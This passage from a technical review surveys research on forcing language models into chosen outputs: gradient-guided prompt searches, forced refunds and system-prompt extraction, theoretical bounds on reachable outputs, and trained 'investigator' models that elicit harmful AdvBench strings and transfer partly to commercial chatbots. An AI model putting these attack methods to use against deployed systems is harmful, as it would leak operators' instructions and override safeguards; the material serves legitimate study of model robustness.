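These experiments used base models, which had been trained to continue text but not to refuse requests. Most of the targets would have been harmless anyway. The percentages therefore don't measure how strong a safeguard is, but they do show that a few tokens can greatly change which token a model chooses next.

We also can't estimate the success rate for a 16-token sentence by multiplying 0.97 by itself 16 times, because a single prompt has to work for every token. The true rate could be lower, because the same ten prompt tokens would have to control sixteen output tokens. It could also be higher, because a model that has produced the first half of a familiar sentence will often finish it unaided. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to later work, which has found that prompt length can limit them severely.

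Comparing model families is also difficult because each has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Llama's vocabulary is about half the size of Falcon's, so a word that is one token for Falcon may be two for Llama, and "ten tokens" or "one target" can mean different amounts of text. Llama-7b's slightly higher score on true next tokens is therefore poor evidence that it is easier to control. The two Falcon models are a better comparison, and they scored almost the same on this test despite their difference in size.

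### GenCtrl: controllable sets in dialogue

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Apple researchers, applies ideas from control theory to chatbots that follow instructions. It changes both the target and the input. The targets are measured properties of a reply, such as its length or formality, and the inputs are ordinary requests.

In the string-length task, the user asks for a string of one to ten characters, with the length chosen at random. If the reply has the wrong length, the model receives an automatic message with the requested and actual lengths and a request to try again. The dialogue can continue for up to five turns. Every dialogue starts from one of many opening remarks written by another language model.

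An opening's reachable set contains every length that at least one of the requests produces. The controllable set contains every length reachable from nearly all openings, which in these experiments meant at least 90 percent. The researchers estimate both sets by sampling, which requires only black-box access.

The sampling comes with a guarantee. Suppose that, from a given opening, some length turns up with probability at least $p$. The chance that $m$ independent dialogues all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. If there are $N$ possible lengths, the chance of missing any such length is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep that below a chosen error rate $\delta$, one needs

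$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

and at least $N$ dialogues in any case. For ten lengths, with $p$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the answer is 104. When Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on a formality task that also needed 104 samples, about 40 were enough in practice.

To estimate the controllable set, they repeat the sampling for many openings and keep only the values that appear in every reachable set. For ten lengths and an overall confidence of 95 percent, their formulas require about 60 openings and about 200 dialogues from each. With that confidence, the estimate contains very little that fewer than 90 percent of openings can reach. However, it can leave out too much, because a length is removed if it is missing from even one reachable set. A length that exactly 90 percent of openings can reach meets the definition of controllable, but it would almost certainly be missing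 from an estimate based on 60 openings.

Fixed-target search offers no such guarantee about outputs it fails to find, but the guarantee in *GenCtrl* applies only to the kind of request the researchers sampled. Plain requests for a certain number of characters would almost never include the strange token strings that a gradient-guided search produces. A hostile prompt might therefore produce a nine-character output even if the method classifies that length as unreachable. Cheng and colleagues mention adversarial inputs as a possible future use of their method.

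The string-length experiments used versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The prompts contained no examples, and each dialogue had five turns. Larger models had larger controllable sets, and the lengths they produced matched the requests more closely. Most of the improvement came between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models probably had difficulty early on because they process tokens, which often contain several characters, so counting characters is an unnatural task for them. In a separate comparison of three small models, the best, Google's Gemma3-4B, had only eight of the ten lengths in its controllable set, even with five worked examples in the prompt.

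A model can have a large controllable set without doing what the user asks. For example, a model that answered every request for five characters with six, and every request for six with five, would still reach both lengths. Cheng and colleagues therefore report separately how closely the outputs match the requests. Conversely, the model SmolLM3-3B was right most of the time when asked for an even or an odd number, but it did not count as controllable because its success depended on the opening remark.

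All of this is legitimate control, which developers call steerability, so a higher score is better. A model that can't write a nine-character string on request lacks a skill and isn't resisting control. The larger Qwen3 models therefore score higher because they follow instructions better, and we can't infer from their scores whether they would be easier or harder to force into an output they had been trained to refuse.

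## Random digits: how prompt length limits the output

Bhargava and colleagues forced only one token at a time, but in February 2024 Geiping and colleagues forced a random string of 15 digits. In what they call the numbers test, they searched for a user message of 256 tokens and found one that made Llama-2-7B-Chat reply with those digits every time. Another message did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version, so its greater size did not protect it.

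The attacker's message had about 17 times as many tokens as the reply. For security, it matters whether an attacker needs that much text, and whether some outputs are too long for a prompt of a given length to control. There are only so many short prompts, and counting them partly answers these questions.

### Why use a meaningless target

Refusal training makes a forbidden sentence harder to force from a model, while the model's knowledge of English makes it easier. A random fifteen-digit number avoids both effects. Nobody trained Llama 2 to refuse it, and the earlier digits don't help predict the later ones, so the prompt has to determine all fifteen.

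The number is also a very unlikely reply. Llama 2 had learned to answer in sentences and to open by agreeing or declining, and Geiping and colleagues put the target's probability without the attack at 0 percent. A random guess at 15 digits has a 1 in $10^{15}$ chance of being right. The system prompt also instructed the model to explain the problem whenever a question made no sense, so it should have done that for the 256 tokens of gibberish.

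The numbers test measures how much arbitrary content an input can put into a reply. A model could do badly on it and still refuse harmful requests well. Taken alone, the test can't rule out that the attack worked only because digits are harmless and lie outside what the safety training covered. Geiping and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the same method forced profanity, which the training did cover.

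Fifteen random digits are easier to force than fifteen random tokens. Once the model is writing digits, each digit is one of ten possibilities, while each token is one of the 32,000 in Llama 2's vocabulary. Specifying 15 digits therefore takes about 50 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Specifying 15 arbitrary tokens takes about 225.

As in the earlier tests, the prompts could have contained the digits they were meant to produce, but copying probably does not explain every success. The group also found working prompts made only of non-alphabetic symbols and others made only of non-Latin text, and the excerpts they print from these contain no digits.

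### How the test worked

The group searched with GCG, the gradient-guided method from the harmful-strings test, using 512 candidates a round. They ran it for 500 to 3,000 rounds depending on the difficulty of the target, so a hard target could take about 1.5 million runs of the model. They kept Llama 2's original system prompt throughout. That prompt suited a test of control because it led the model to refuse too many harmless requests, which is why Meta had by then withdrawn it.

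The search could use only a restricted set of tokens, usually the 25,420 in Llama 2's vocabulary that consist of ASCII characters (the letters, digits and symbols on a standard English keyboard). One reason for using ASCII was that the search assembles tokens but an attacker submits text, which the tokenizer may split into different tokens from the ones the search chose. Such mismatches are rarer with ASCII. Other sets were much smaller, including sets of 94 single characters, 64 invisible characters and 48 marks that stack above and below letters. The search struggled to find realistic attacks with the last two sets.

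The score is again the average overlap with the target over 50 sampled replies. A perfect score on 50 samples is stronger evidence than a single greedy match. If the model produced the target number with a probability below 94 percent, 50 successes in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes searches that stop at the first greedy match. The prompts they find often make the right token only slightly more probable than the next most likely one, so a small numerical difference changes that token and the rest of the output after it.

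### Longer targets need longer prompts

Geiping and colleagues repeated the numbers test over a grid of target lengths and prompt lengths. Longer targets needed longer prompts, roughly in proportion, which they took as support for a theorem by Wolf and colleagues on what long prompts can make a model do. They also suspected that the prompt has to grow faster than the target. The prompt and the reply share the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so the prompt length needed limits how long a forced reply can be. If each target token always needed 17 prompt tokens, a 4,096-token window would have room for a forced reply of about 227 tokens. The limit would be lower if longer targets needed more prompt tokens per target token.

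The grid could not settle this because GCG makes random choices, and two searches for the same target can end differently. The group warned that a better search method might change the relationship. GCG also puts long prompts at a disadvantage because it replaces only one token per round. In 500 rounds, it can revise each position of a 20-token prompt 25 times on average, but each position of a 256-token prompt only about twice. Unless the number of rounds grows with prompt length, the extra tokens will be poorly chosen, so more tokens will seem necessary than actually are.

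The longest target they report was the abstract of their own paper. They made Llama-2-7B-Chat recite it with an average overlap of 62 percent, using a prompt much longer than the abstract. Some of the abstract's words appear in that prompt, so including part of the answer had again helped the search.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, had already estimated that controlling each output token of a much smaller model, with 70 million parameters, took about eight input tokens, replaced one at a time. That is fewer than the 17 per digit in the numbers test, but Geiping and colleagues never claimed that 256 was the minimum. Both figures measure what a particular search achieved on a particular model, and a better search could lower them.

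### A refund, a silence and a hidden prompt

The same researchers forced several other outputs that an operator would care about more than a random number. In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat acted as a car dealership's service bot, instructed never to give a refund whatever the complaint. The target was a reply that granted a full refund and asked for the customer's bank details. A 64-token attack added to an ordinary refund request scored 100 percent. The best result they report for the 70-billion-parameter model was about 43 percent.

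Many of the refund prompts contain misspelled pieces of the wanted reply. When the search could use only non-alphabetic symbols, the refund score fell to about 10 percent, but the search still got a perfect score on the numbers test. A likely reason for the difference is that the refund reply is longer and contradicts an explicit instruction, so it helps to put its words into the prompt. However, each of these figures comes from a single printed example.

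Another target was the end-of-sequence token, which ends the model's reply. If the model produces it immediately, the user gets no answer. The prompt had to work after any conversation, so the group optimized it on random conversations from a public dataset. A prompt of sixteen tokens was enough, though some of the ten they list are longer. Nine of the ten scored 100 percent and one scored 73 percent. Bhargava and colleagues also used one-token targets, but here a single prompt has to force the token in many contexts.

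Attacks to extract the hidden system prompt had no fixed target string. The search used a collection of system prompts, and the attack then had to make the model repeat other prompts that the search had never seen, despite an instruction to keep them secret. The best attack scored 90 percent. Others on the same model scored between 63 and 82 percent, and an attack that also tried to have the text emailed to the attacker scored 55 percent.

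In this last case, a short attack can produce a reply of almost any length, because the content is already in the context and the attack only has to start the copying. The group also found a 64-token prompt that lengthened Llama 2's average reply from 128 tokens to 6,019, most of it gibberish. A short prompt can therefore cause a very long output, but prompt length still limits how many different outputs the attacker can choose between.

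### Counting the reachable outputs

Suppose that everything in the context is fixed except a prompt of $m$ tokens, each chosen from a set of $|V|$ permitted tokens. There are $|V|^m$ such prompts. Under greedy decoding each prompt gives one output, so the number of reachable outputs satisfies

$$|R^m| \le |V|^m$$

Different prompts may produce the same reply, so the true number of distinct replies is usually smaller. Allowing prompts of up to $m$ tokens adds the counts for the shorter lengths, but these hardly change the total when the vocabulary is large.

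There are $10^{15}$ strings of 15 digits. To reach all of them, the number of prompts must be at least as large:

$$|V|^m \ge 10^{15}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{15 \ln 10}{\ln |V|}$$

For the 25,420 ASCII tokens, the right-hand side is about 3.4, so the prompt needs at least four tokens. There are about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ three-token prompts, so at least 98 percent of the numbers have no three-token prompt that produces them. The table gives the minimum for four of the token sets that Geiping and colleagues used, with the score they report for each on the numbers test.

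| Permitted tokens | Size of set | Fewest tokens that could cover all 15-digit strings | Average overlap in the numbers test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 4 | 100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 4 | 100% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 5 | 100% |
| Single characters | 94 | 8 | 31% |

The minimum applies to covering every number, not to producing a particular one. A single token might be enough for some numbers. For example, 314159265358979 is the first 15 digits of pi, and a short question about pi could well produce it. Most 15-digit numbers have no such description. The argument shows that three-token prompts can reach at most a small share of 15-digit numbers, but it doesn't identify which ones.

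The argument also doesn't explain why the search needed many more than four tokens. Four would be enough only if nearly every prompt led to a different number, but a chatbot responds to most four-token messages with a sentence. The low score for single characters isn't due to counting either, since eight characters would in principle be enough. Either the model responds less flexibly to such strings or the search was worse at finding good ones.

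The limit still holds when the model samples its output. One prompt can lead to many outputs, but at most one of them can have a probability above one half. So there are still at most $|V|^m$ outputs that an attacker can get more than half the time. By trying many times, an attacker can also get less likely outputs.

If the target consists of $n$ arbitrary tokens from the same vocabulary as the prompt, the reachable share is at most

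$$\frac{|V|^m}{|V|^n} = |V|^{-(n-m)}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, prompts even one token shorter than the target can produce at most one in 32,000 strings of the target's length. So for random strings of tokens, no search can find a prompt much shorter than the uninteresting solution, "repeat after me" followed by the string, which is only a few tokens longer than the target.

### One vector, 1,568 tokens

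The limit is far looser for someone who can feed vectors into the model directly. A typed token selects one of about 32,000 embeddings, which is about 15 bits of choice, while an embedding with 2,048 entries of 16 bits each has 32,768 bits. Few attackers have such access, but Fort points out two ways to get it. Some models receive images as vectors placed among the text, and some retrieval systems, which look up documents for a model, pass them on as vectors rather than tokens.

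Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text one vector can make a model produce. They kept the model's weights fixed, put a separate vector in front of each text, and used gradients to adjust the vector's entries until the model predicted the text correctly. This avoided the main difficulty of GCG, which is choosing discrete tokens.

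Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from one vector. A passage counted as reproduced if the model predicted 99 percent of its tokens correctly when given the true preceding tokens at each step, which is a little looser than exact match. The passages came from old books that were probably in the training data. To test whether memorization explained the result, the researchers also used fan fiction published after October 2024, too late for the models to have trained on it, and found the same maximum. The model still reproduced 792 tokens from one vector when the text was words drawn at random from a list of 100,000.

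One vector could reproduce about twice as many tokens of book text as of random words, because the model can already predict much of a book and the vector only has to supply the rest. Kuratov and colleagues measured this by comparing the total loss on the text before and after adding the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector reduced the loss by nearly the same amount for books and random words, within 7 percent. The model could reproduce any text perfectly if its total loss without the vector was below this amount.

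More vectors held more text, almost in proportion. Llama-3.2-1B managed 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from sixteen, somewhat short of the 8,192 that exact proportion would give. The same counting argument gives a ceiling. A vector of $d$ entries with $b$ bits each can determine at most

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

arbitrary tokens, which for Llama-3.2-1B is about 1,931. The model reached roughly a quarter of that with book text and less with random words.

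Fort had found a similar proportionality in 2023, in models of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He changed the vectors of the first few tokens of a text and counted how many of the following tokens he could control. In the 70-million-parameter model, changing one token's vector controlled about 24 output tokens, while replacing one token with another controlled about an eighth of a token. Per bit of input, the amounts of output that the two attacks controlled differed by less than a factor of two. Vectors therefore seem to control more output than tokens mostly because they carry more information.

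These results make it less likely that longer outputs inherently require disproportionately longer inputs. When the search can adjust the input continuously, output length rises almost in proportion to input length. The faster growth in prompt length that Geiping and colleagues suspected may come from the difficulty of choosing hundreds of discrete tokens well, although nobody has shown this for typed prompts on a chatbot.

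### A bound for continuous prompts

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns the counting argument into a theorem about such vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that any output has some input that produces it, but their proof lets embeddings vary continuously, so the number of inputs is infinite. A computer rounds every number, so two inputs that are too close for the model to distinguish must give the same output.

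The theorem considers a prompt of $m$ vectors with $d$ entries each, which is $dm$ numbers in all. Suppose that each lies between $-r$ and $r$, and that the model cannot distinguish numbers closer than $\varepsilon$. There are then about $1 + 2r/\varepsilon$ distinguishable values for each number, and the count of reachable outputs is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

There are $|V|^n$ possible strings of $n$ tokens. They outnumber the distinguishable prompts as soon as

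$$n > C\,m, \qquad \text{where} \qquad C = \frac{d \,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}$$

The threshold grows linearly with prompt length, by $C$ tokens for each added vector. Beyond the threshold, each further output token multiplies the number of possible strings by $|V|$ while the number of prompts stays the same, so the largest share of strings that prompts could reach decays exponentially. The theorem also covers typed tokens, which are a special case of vectors, but the plain count of $|V|^m$ gives a much tighter limit for them.

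Pythia-160M, a small open model, has $d = 768$ and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The researchers estimated $r$ at about 64 and took $\varepsilon$ as 1/1,024, so each number in the vector has about 130,000 distinguishable values and $C$ is about 835. At any length above 835 tokens, one vector can't reach some strings. Ten tokens past that length, it can reach at most one string in $10^{47}$.

They compared this with a stricter version of the cramming experiment. They optimized prompts of one to five vectors, tried 20 targets for each combination of prompt length and target length, and required the greedy output to match the target exactly. The targets were passages from books or strings of random tokens, and the models had at most about three billion parameters. Success stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped. In their main example, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the length at which the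 model reproduced half the targets rose almost linearly with the number of vectors. As in the earlier cramming tests, it rose faster for book text than for random tokens.

The predicted slope was higher than the measured one, as an upper bound should be. On book text, the ratio of predicted to measured slope ranged from about 8 to 20 across seven models. Two refinements reduced it to between about 5 and 11. One replaced the assumed range of values with a tighter estimate of the region that the vectors occupy. The other accounted for tokens having unequal shares of this region. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one token is the most probable next token for about 81 percent of points sampled there, while most tokens have a tiny share, so strings of those tokens are hard to produce. Meyer and colleagues say that the bound is tight to within a factor of 10, which is roughly right for the refined version.

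This is a good match for a calculation that uses only a few properties of each model, but the calculation doesn't explain the observed drop. For Pythia-160M, dividing the slope of 835 by the reported ratio of 9.24 gives about 90 tokens per vector. At 90 tokens the theorem rules out nothing, because there are still far more distinguishable prompts than strings. The exponential decay it proves begins only near 835. Something else must make success drop so much earlier, such as the way the model uses its vectors or the limits of the search.

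The measured slope evidently depends partly on the search. The same division gives about 140 tokens per vector for Llama-3.2-1B, whereas Kuratov and colleagues got 512 tokens from a single vector on that model. Their looser success rule may explain some of the difference, and more thorough optimization may explain some of the rest. Either way, a measured slope is only a lower bound on how many tokens each vector can make the model produce.

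Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of reachable outputs stays finite however long the prompt becomes. The proof further assumes, roughly, that changing a small enough fraction of a very long input does not affect the model's output. They illustrate the result by training models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then testing them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent for short strings and fell abruptly past a length that differed between models. But with Pythia-160M's constants, their formula puts the limit at a token count with more than 4,000 digits, so the copying failures must have another cause, such as training that did not carry over to longer strings. They leave a proper test of the theorem to future work.

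### From random strings to harmful sentences

Counting strings proves that a long string drawn at random is almost certainly unreachable, but nearly all such strings are gibberish that no attacker wants. The sentences an attacker might want are a tiny fraction of the total, so the proof doesn't show whether they are reachable.

In the harmful-strings test, counting the possible prompts does not rule out any of the targets. The targets averaged 16 tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 gives about $10^{72}$ strings of that length, compared with $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Even a service that limited its users to four tokens would allow about $10^{18}$ prompts, far more than the 574 sentences in AdvBench, so a short limit on input would not guarantee that any of those sentences was impossible to produce.

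Meaningful text is also easier to elicit than random text of the same length, because part of it comes from the model rather than the prompt. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) uses this to measure memorization, dividing the length of a target text by the length of the shortest prompt found that elicits it. A ratio above one counts as evidence that the model memorized the text, because such a ratio is almost always impossible for random tokens. For example, a four-token prompt elicits a twelve-token line from *Hamlet*, a ratio of three.

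A high ratio is also possible without memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports prompts shorter than their targets for two quotations, one of which was newer than the model's training data and so could not have been memorized. Apparently, a short prompt can give enough of a hint, sometimes by reusing the target's main words, for the model to complete the rest from its general knowledge of language. The same would apply to a harmful sentence in ordinary English, even one absent from the training data.

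Refusal training makes a forbidden sentence less probable, so the prompt has to supply more information to produce it. None of the experiments with vectors measured this increase. It may not matter much for short outputs, since Bhargava and colleagues found that some of the least likely single tokens needed only a few prompt tokens, and one vector can determine hundreds of tokens.

Prompt length limits an attacker who needs a long random output, such as an exact cryptographic key. To be able to produce any 300-digit number, an attacker would need prompts of at least 69 ASCII tokens, and probably thousands of tokens with the search methods of 2024. A threat or a short malicious command contains far less information, so if a search fails to find a prompt that produces one, the cause is almost always the model's training or the search itself, not a shortage of possible prompts.

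## Any string on request: a model trained to write the prompts

GCG starts its search over for every target. Zou and colleagues used about 256,000 runs of the model on one forbidden sentence, and the next sentence took as many again. In February 2025, Li and colleagues moved most of that computation into training. They trained a language model, which they call an investigator, to read a target string and write a prompt in ordinary language to elicit it. After training, the investigator only has to write a few candidate prompts for each new target. With 25 candidates per string, it got Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, to produce 98.8 percent of the AdvBench strings word for word.

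### What the training rewards

Let $p_m$ be the probabilities of the model under attack, and let $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ be the probability that the investigator writes prompt $x$ when it is given target $y$. The training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid y)\big] \;-\; \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_m(x)\big]$$

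The averages run over many targets and over the prompts that the investigator writes for them. The first term is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so it rewards prompts that make the target likely. The second is the entropy of the investigator's output, which is high when the investigator spreads probability over many different prompts. The third penalizes prompts to which the attacked model assigns low probability, which discourages gibberish. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much diversity and fluency count.

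If both weights are 1, the best possible investigator follows Bayes' rule and writes each prompt with probability proportional to $p_m(x)\,p_m(y \mid x)$. To use invented numbers, suppose the target is "over the lazy dog." The prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" has probability $10^{-12}$ as text and produces the target 80 percent of the time, while a gibberish prompt has probability $10^{-40}$ and produces it 95 percent of the time. The investigator should then write the fox prompt about $10^{28}$ times as often. GCG would score the gibberish higher because it counts only how likely a prompt is to produce the target.

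### Three stages of training

The first stage relies on the fact that it is easy to get a model's reply to a given prompt but hard to find a prompt that produces a given reply. The researchers took a large set of prompts, recorded the model's greedy reply to each, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. For the attacks on the chat model, they used about 110,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They had first removed near-duplicates because a few users had contributed many similar messages.

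The resulting investigator writes prompts on the right topic but seldom elicits the exact words. It elicited only 2.6 percent of the harmful strings. It had learned mostly from ordinary chatbot replies, which look nothing like a one-sentence threat.

The second stage trains on comparisons, with a method called direct preference optimization, or DPO. The investigator writes several prompts for a target, and software computes $p_m(y \mid x)$ for each of them. This requires the attacked model's token probabilities but not its gradients. The prompts then go into pairs, each with a better prompt $x^w$ and a worse one $x^l$. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the amount by which an update raises the log-probability that the investigator writes prompt $x$ for this target. Training maximizes

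$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(x^w) - \Delta(x^l)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows as the better prompt becomes more likely than before and the worse one less likely. A larger $\beta$ keeps the investigator closer to where it started. The updated investigator then writes new prompts, and the process repeats.

In some runs, this stage collapsed into prompts of the form "repeat after me." A request to repeat works for almost any target, so it beats most prompts that depend on what the target is about. Each win makes such requests more common among the next candidates, until few other prompts are left to compare them with. DPO also has only one weight, which fixes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ at the same value, so the researchers could not push for more diversity without also pushing harder for fluent text. After too many training iterations,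 the investigator began to write gibberish and its success rate could drop sharply.

The third stage repeats the preference training but subtracts a penalty for prompts that earlier rounds would have written. In round $i$, a prompt's score is

$$\log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_\theta^{(i-1)}(x \mid y)$$

where $p_\theta^{(i-1)}$ is the average of all the investigators so far. Suppose a request to repeat has a log-probability of −0.1 of producing the target, and the earlier investigators wrote that request with log-probability −4. A new kind of prompt does worse at producing the target, at −1, but the earlier investigators would almost never have written it, at −30. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the value used for the strings, the old prompt scores 1.9 and the new one 14, so the new one wins. Random characters would also be new, which is why the pull toward fluent text has to stay in place.

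The final investigator is a mixture of the investigators from all rounds. The procedure amounts to the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that improves a mixture by adding one component at a time.

In one printed example, the target is an encyclopedia passage about the red panda. After preference training, the investigator wrote a prompt that was nearly a copy of the passage. In the next round, it wrote a list of facts about the animal, with its common names, size and weight. A round later, it wrote the opening of a news story about research on the species. The example doesn't involve a safeguard, but it shows how different the prompts for one string can be.

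### A test with known prompts

Li and colleagues tested the method on targets that at least one prompt was known to produce. They took 4,096 passages of 64 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and used the base version of Llama-3.1 8B to continue each one with greedy decoding. These continuations were the targets, and the investigator could use any prompt that worked at least as well as the original passage. It had learned from a million other passages in the first stage, and the later stages never used the original prompts.

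| Investigator | Average log-probability of target | With the best of several prompts | Diversity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After preference training | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second round | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Third round | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Fourth round | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of all rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

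Preference training improved the average prompt but cut diversity by more than half. The second round, which had to avoid requests to repeat, produced a worse investigator than the one it started from, and it took two more rounds to recover. The mixture has a mediocre average but gives the best result when it can write several prompts and keep the best one, presumably because different kinds of prompt suit different passages. That result matters more than the average to someone who needs only one prompt that works.

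These figures compare the stages with one another but not with the original prompts, so they don't show how often the investigator met its goal. If they are averages per token, the mixture's best prompts gave a typical target token a probability of about 0.59, so many of the continuations probably contained errors.

Recovering the original prompt is a different problem, usually called inversion. An attacker may use it to read someone's hidden instructions. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) counts a search as successful only if it finds the exact input, and reports that longer inputs are harder to recover, though not exponentially so. *PTP* (2026) trains a reverse model, as Li's first stage does, but has it write the prompt from the last token to the first. Its formal definition of inversion is looser and accepts any prompt that makes the model's output close enough to the given reply, which makes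 inversion nearly the same task as fixed-target search.

### The harmful strings

For each of the 574 AdvBench strings, a prompt succeeded if greedy decoding produced the target. The investigator wrote 25 prompts of at most 128 tokens for each string, and the researchers kept the one most likely to succeed. After preference training alone, the investigator succeeded on 98.8 percent of the strings, or all but seven. In later rounds, it wrote more varied prompts and succeeded on between 95.3 and 98.1 percent.

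This also took little compute. Preference training used 5,000 practice strings and reached 99 percent in four iterations. If each iteration scored five prompts per string, as in the test with known prompts, the training scored about 100,000 prompts. Even with the 110,000 replies from the first stage added, that is fewer runs of the model than GCG used on one sentence. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the investigator, and generating a whole reply takes longer than scoring one, but the trained investigator could handle hundreds of sentences. Even an investigator with one billion parameters reached 100 percent after ten iterations.

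Li and colleagues list the 98.8 percent in a table with the 57 percent that GCG reached on Llama 2 in 2023, but warn that the numbers aren't directly comparable. The attacked models differ, and so do the strings, since Zou and colleagues used only the first 100. Prompt length may matter more than either difference. GCG had 20 tokens, which leaves almost no room for an instruction once the prompt includes a 16-token sentence, whereas the investigator's 128 tokens leave plenty. On the other hand, GCG could use gibberish, while the investigator had to write something close to ordinary text.

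To make the practice strings, the researchers showed a model three randomly chosen test strings at a time and asked for more of the same kind. Some practice strings may therefore closely resemble test strings, which would normally inflate the success rate. Any resemblance probably made little difference here, because a request to repeat a sentence doesn't depend on what the sentence is about.

For the harmful strings, the investigator seems to have found mostly requests to repeat the target. All the prompts that Li and colleagues print for these strings contain the target in full. Those from the later rounds differ mainly in how they word the instruction, although the third stage did find new approaches to the web passages. The prompts still worked against a model with refusal training, but the group does not report how often a plain request to repeat each string would have worked, so we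 can't tell how much training the investigator helped.

They also ran the investigator on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, using the first words of a compliant reply as the target. A judge model recorded a success for all 50, though the researchers note that it sometimes counts a harmless reply as a success.

### Other models

The same prompts, written for Llama-3.1 8B, worked less well elsewhere.

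| Model | Harmful strings produced |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B-Turbo | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system prompt | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% |

The rates of about 10 percent on GPT-4o and Claude are weak evidence that these models resisted, because nobody searched for prompts against them. The investigator had learned what works on a small Llama, so its prompts unsurprisingly worked best on a larger model from the same family. Exact match also counts a reply as a failure if a few introductory words precede the target sentence, and models may differ in how often they add such words. The rates are therefore lower bounds, and probably loose ones. They are still higher than one might have expected, given that Hayase and colleagues never got an exact string by moving GCG's prompts from one open model to another.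 Prompts in ordinary language seem to transfer between models better than gibberish does.

Some of the attacks' success on other models may have come from real users' attempts to get around ChatGPT's refusals, since WildChat contains some of them. The researchers therefore repeated the first stage with UltraChat, a set of artificial conversations, and tested the result on the 50 harmful requests. Success on Llama-3.1 8B stayed at 100 percent. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 26 percent to zero, and on GPT-4o it fell from 28 percent to zero or from 16 percent to 8 percent, depending on where the attack was placed.

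### From strings to rubrics

In rubric elicitation, the target is a question about the reply, together with the answer the evaluator wants. The question might be whether the reply supports some false belief, with "yes" as the wanted answer. A second model, the verifier, reads the reply and gives a probability for that answer. This probability replaces $p_m(y \mid x)$ in training.

Li and colleagues split this into two string problems. One investigator reads the rubric and writes a reply that would satisfy the verifier, and another searches for a prompt that produces that reply. When they tried to go straight from rubric to prompt, preference training brought no improvement over reversed pairs, with an average log-probability of −1.13 for the wanted answer either way. The two-step version reached −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the prompts used to build the test. It probably does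 better than the direct version because a complete target reply lets the search measure how close it is at every token, while a verdict only judges the reply as a whole.

The investigator was tested on Llama-3.1 8B with two sets of rubrics. The first had 3,600 false claims, taken from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. With 25 tries per claim, the investigator got Llama to support 85.2 percent of them. The second had 3,804 descriptions of disordered thinking or behavior, which a model had extracted from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The investigator succeeded on 80.7 percent of these.

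Investigator models trained only on reversed pairs had already reached 81.7 and 75.5 percent. The later training accounted for nearly all of the success on the harmful strings but added almost nothing on the rubrics. A model without much skill will often hit a loosely defined target in twenty-five tries.

The printed examples also raise doubts about the scoring. One false claim was that a vampire's bite turns the victim into a vampire. The investigator's prompt was a first-person account by someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued the story. The judge scored this as a hallucination, although most readers would call it fiction. Several of the prompts for disordered behavior ask the model to rewrite a text from the point of view of a person who has the trait, so the model's compliance is little evidence that anything is wrong with it.

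Exact match leaves no room for this kind of dispute. Li and colleagues say that some of their results came from exploiting the judge's errors, much as the search by Jones and colleagues had exploited its toxicity classifiers. Several of Li's group work at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory. Its essay *toward a public science of model behavior* recommends writing rubrics only after looking at real examples of a model's behavior, since these bring up borderline cases, like the vampire story, that are hard to foresee.

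### Longer conversations, and tests that stop working

In December 2025, Huang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to conversations of several turns in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They sort methods by how much they interact with the model under test. Methods that use only prior knowledge never query the model, and usually consist of a fixed list of test questions. Offline methods learn from the model's replies to prompts from another source, as in Li's first stage. Online methods send the model their own prompts and learn from the replies.

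Their online investigator was a small model, Qwen3-4B. For each conversation it wrote 32 candidate messages, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. In one version it wrote a single message, and in another it wrote two in a row. In the first multi-turn attempts, the investigator sent the same message every time and the attacked model repeated its reply. The researchers fixed this by penalizing overlap between turns.

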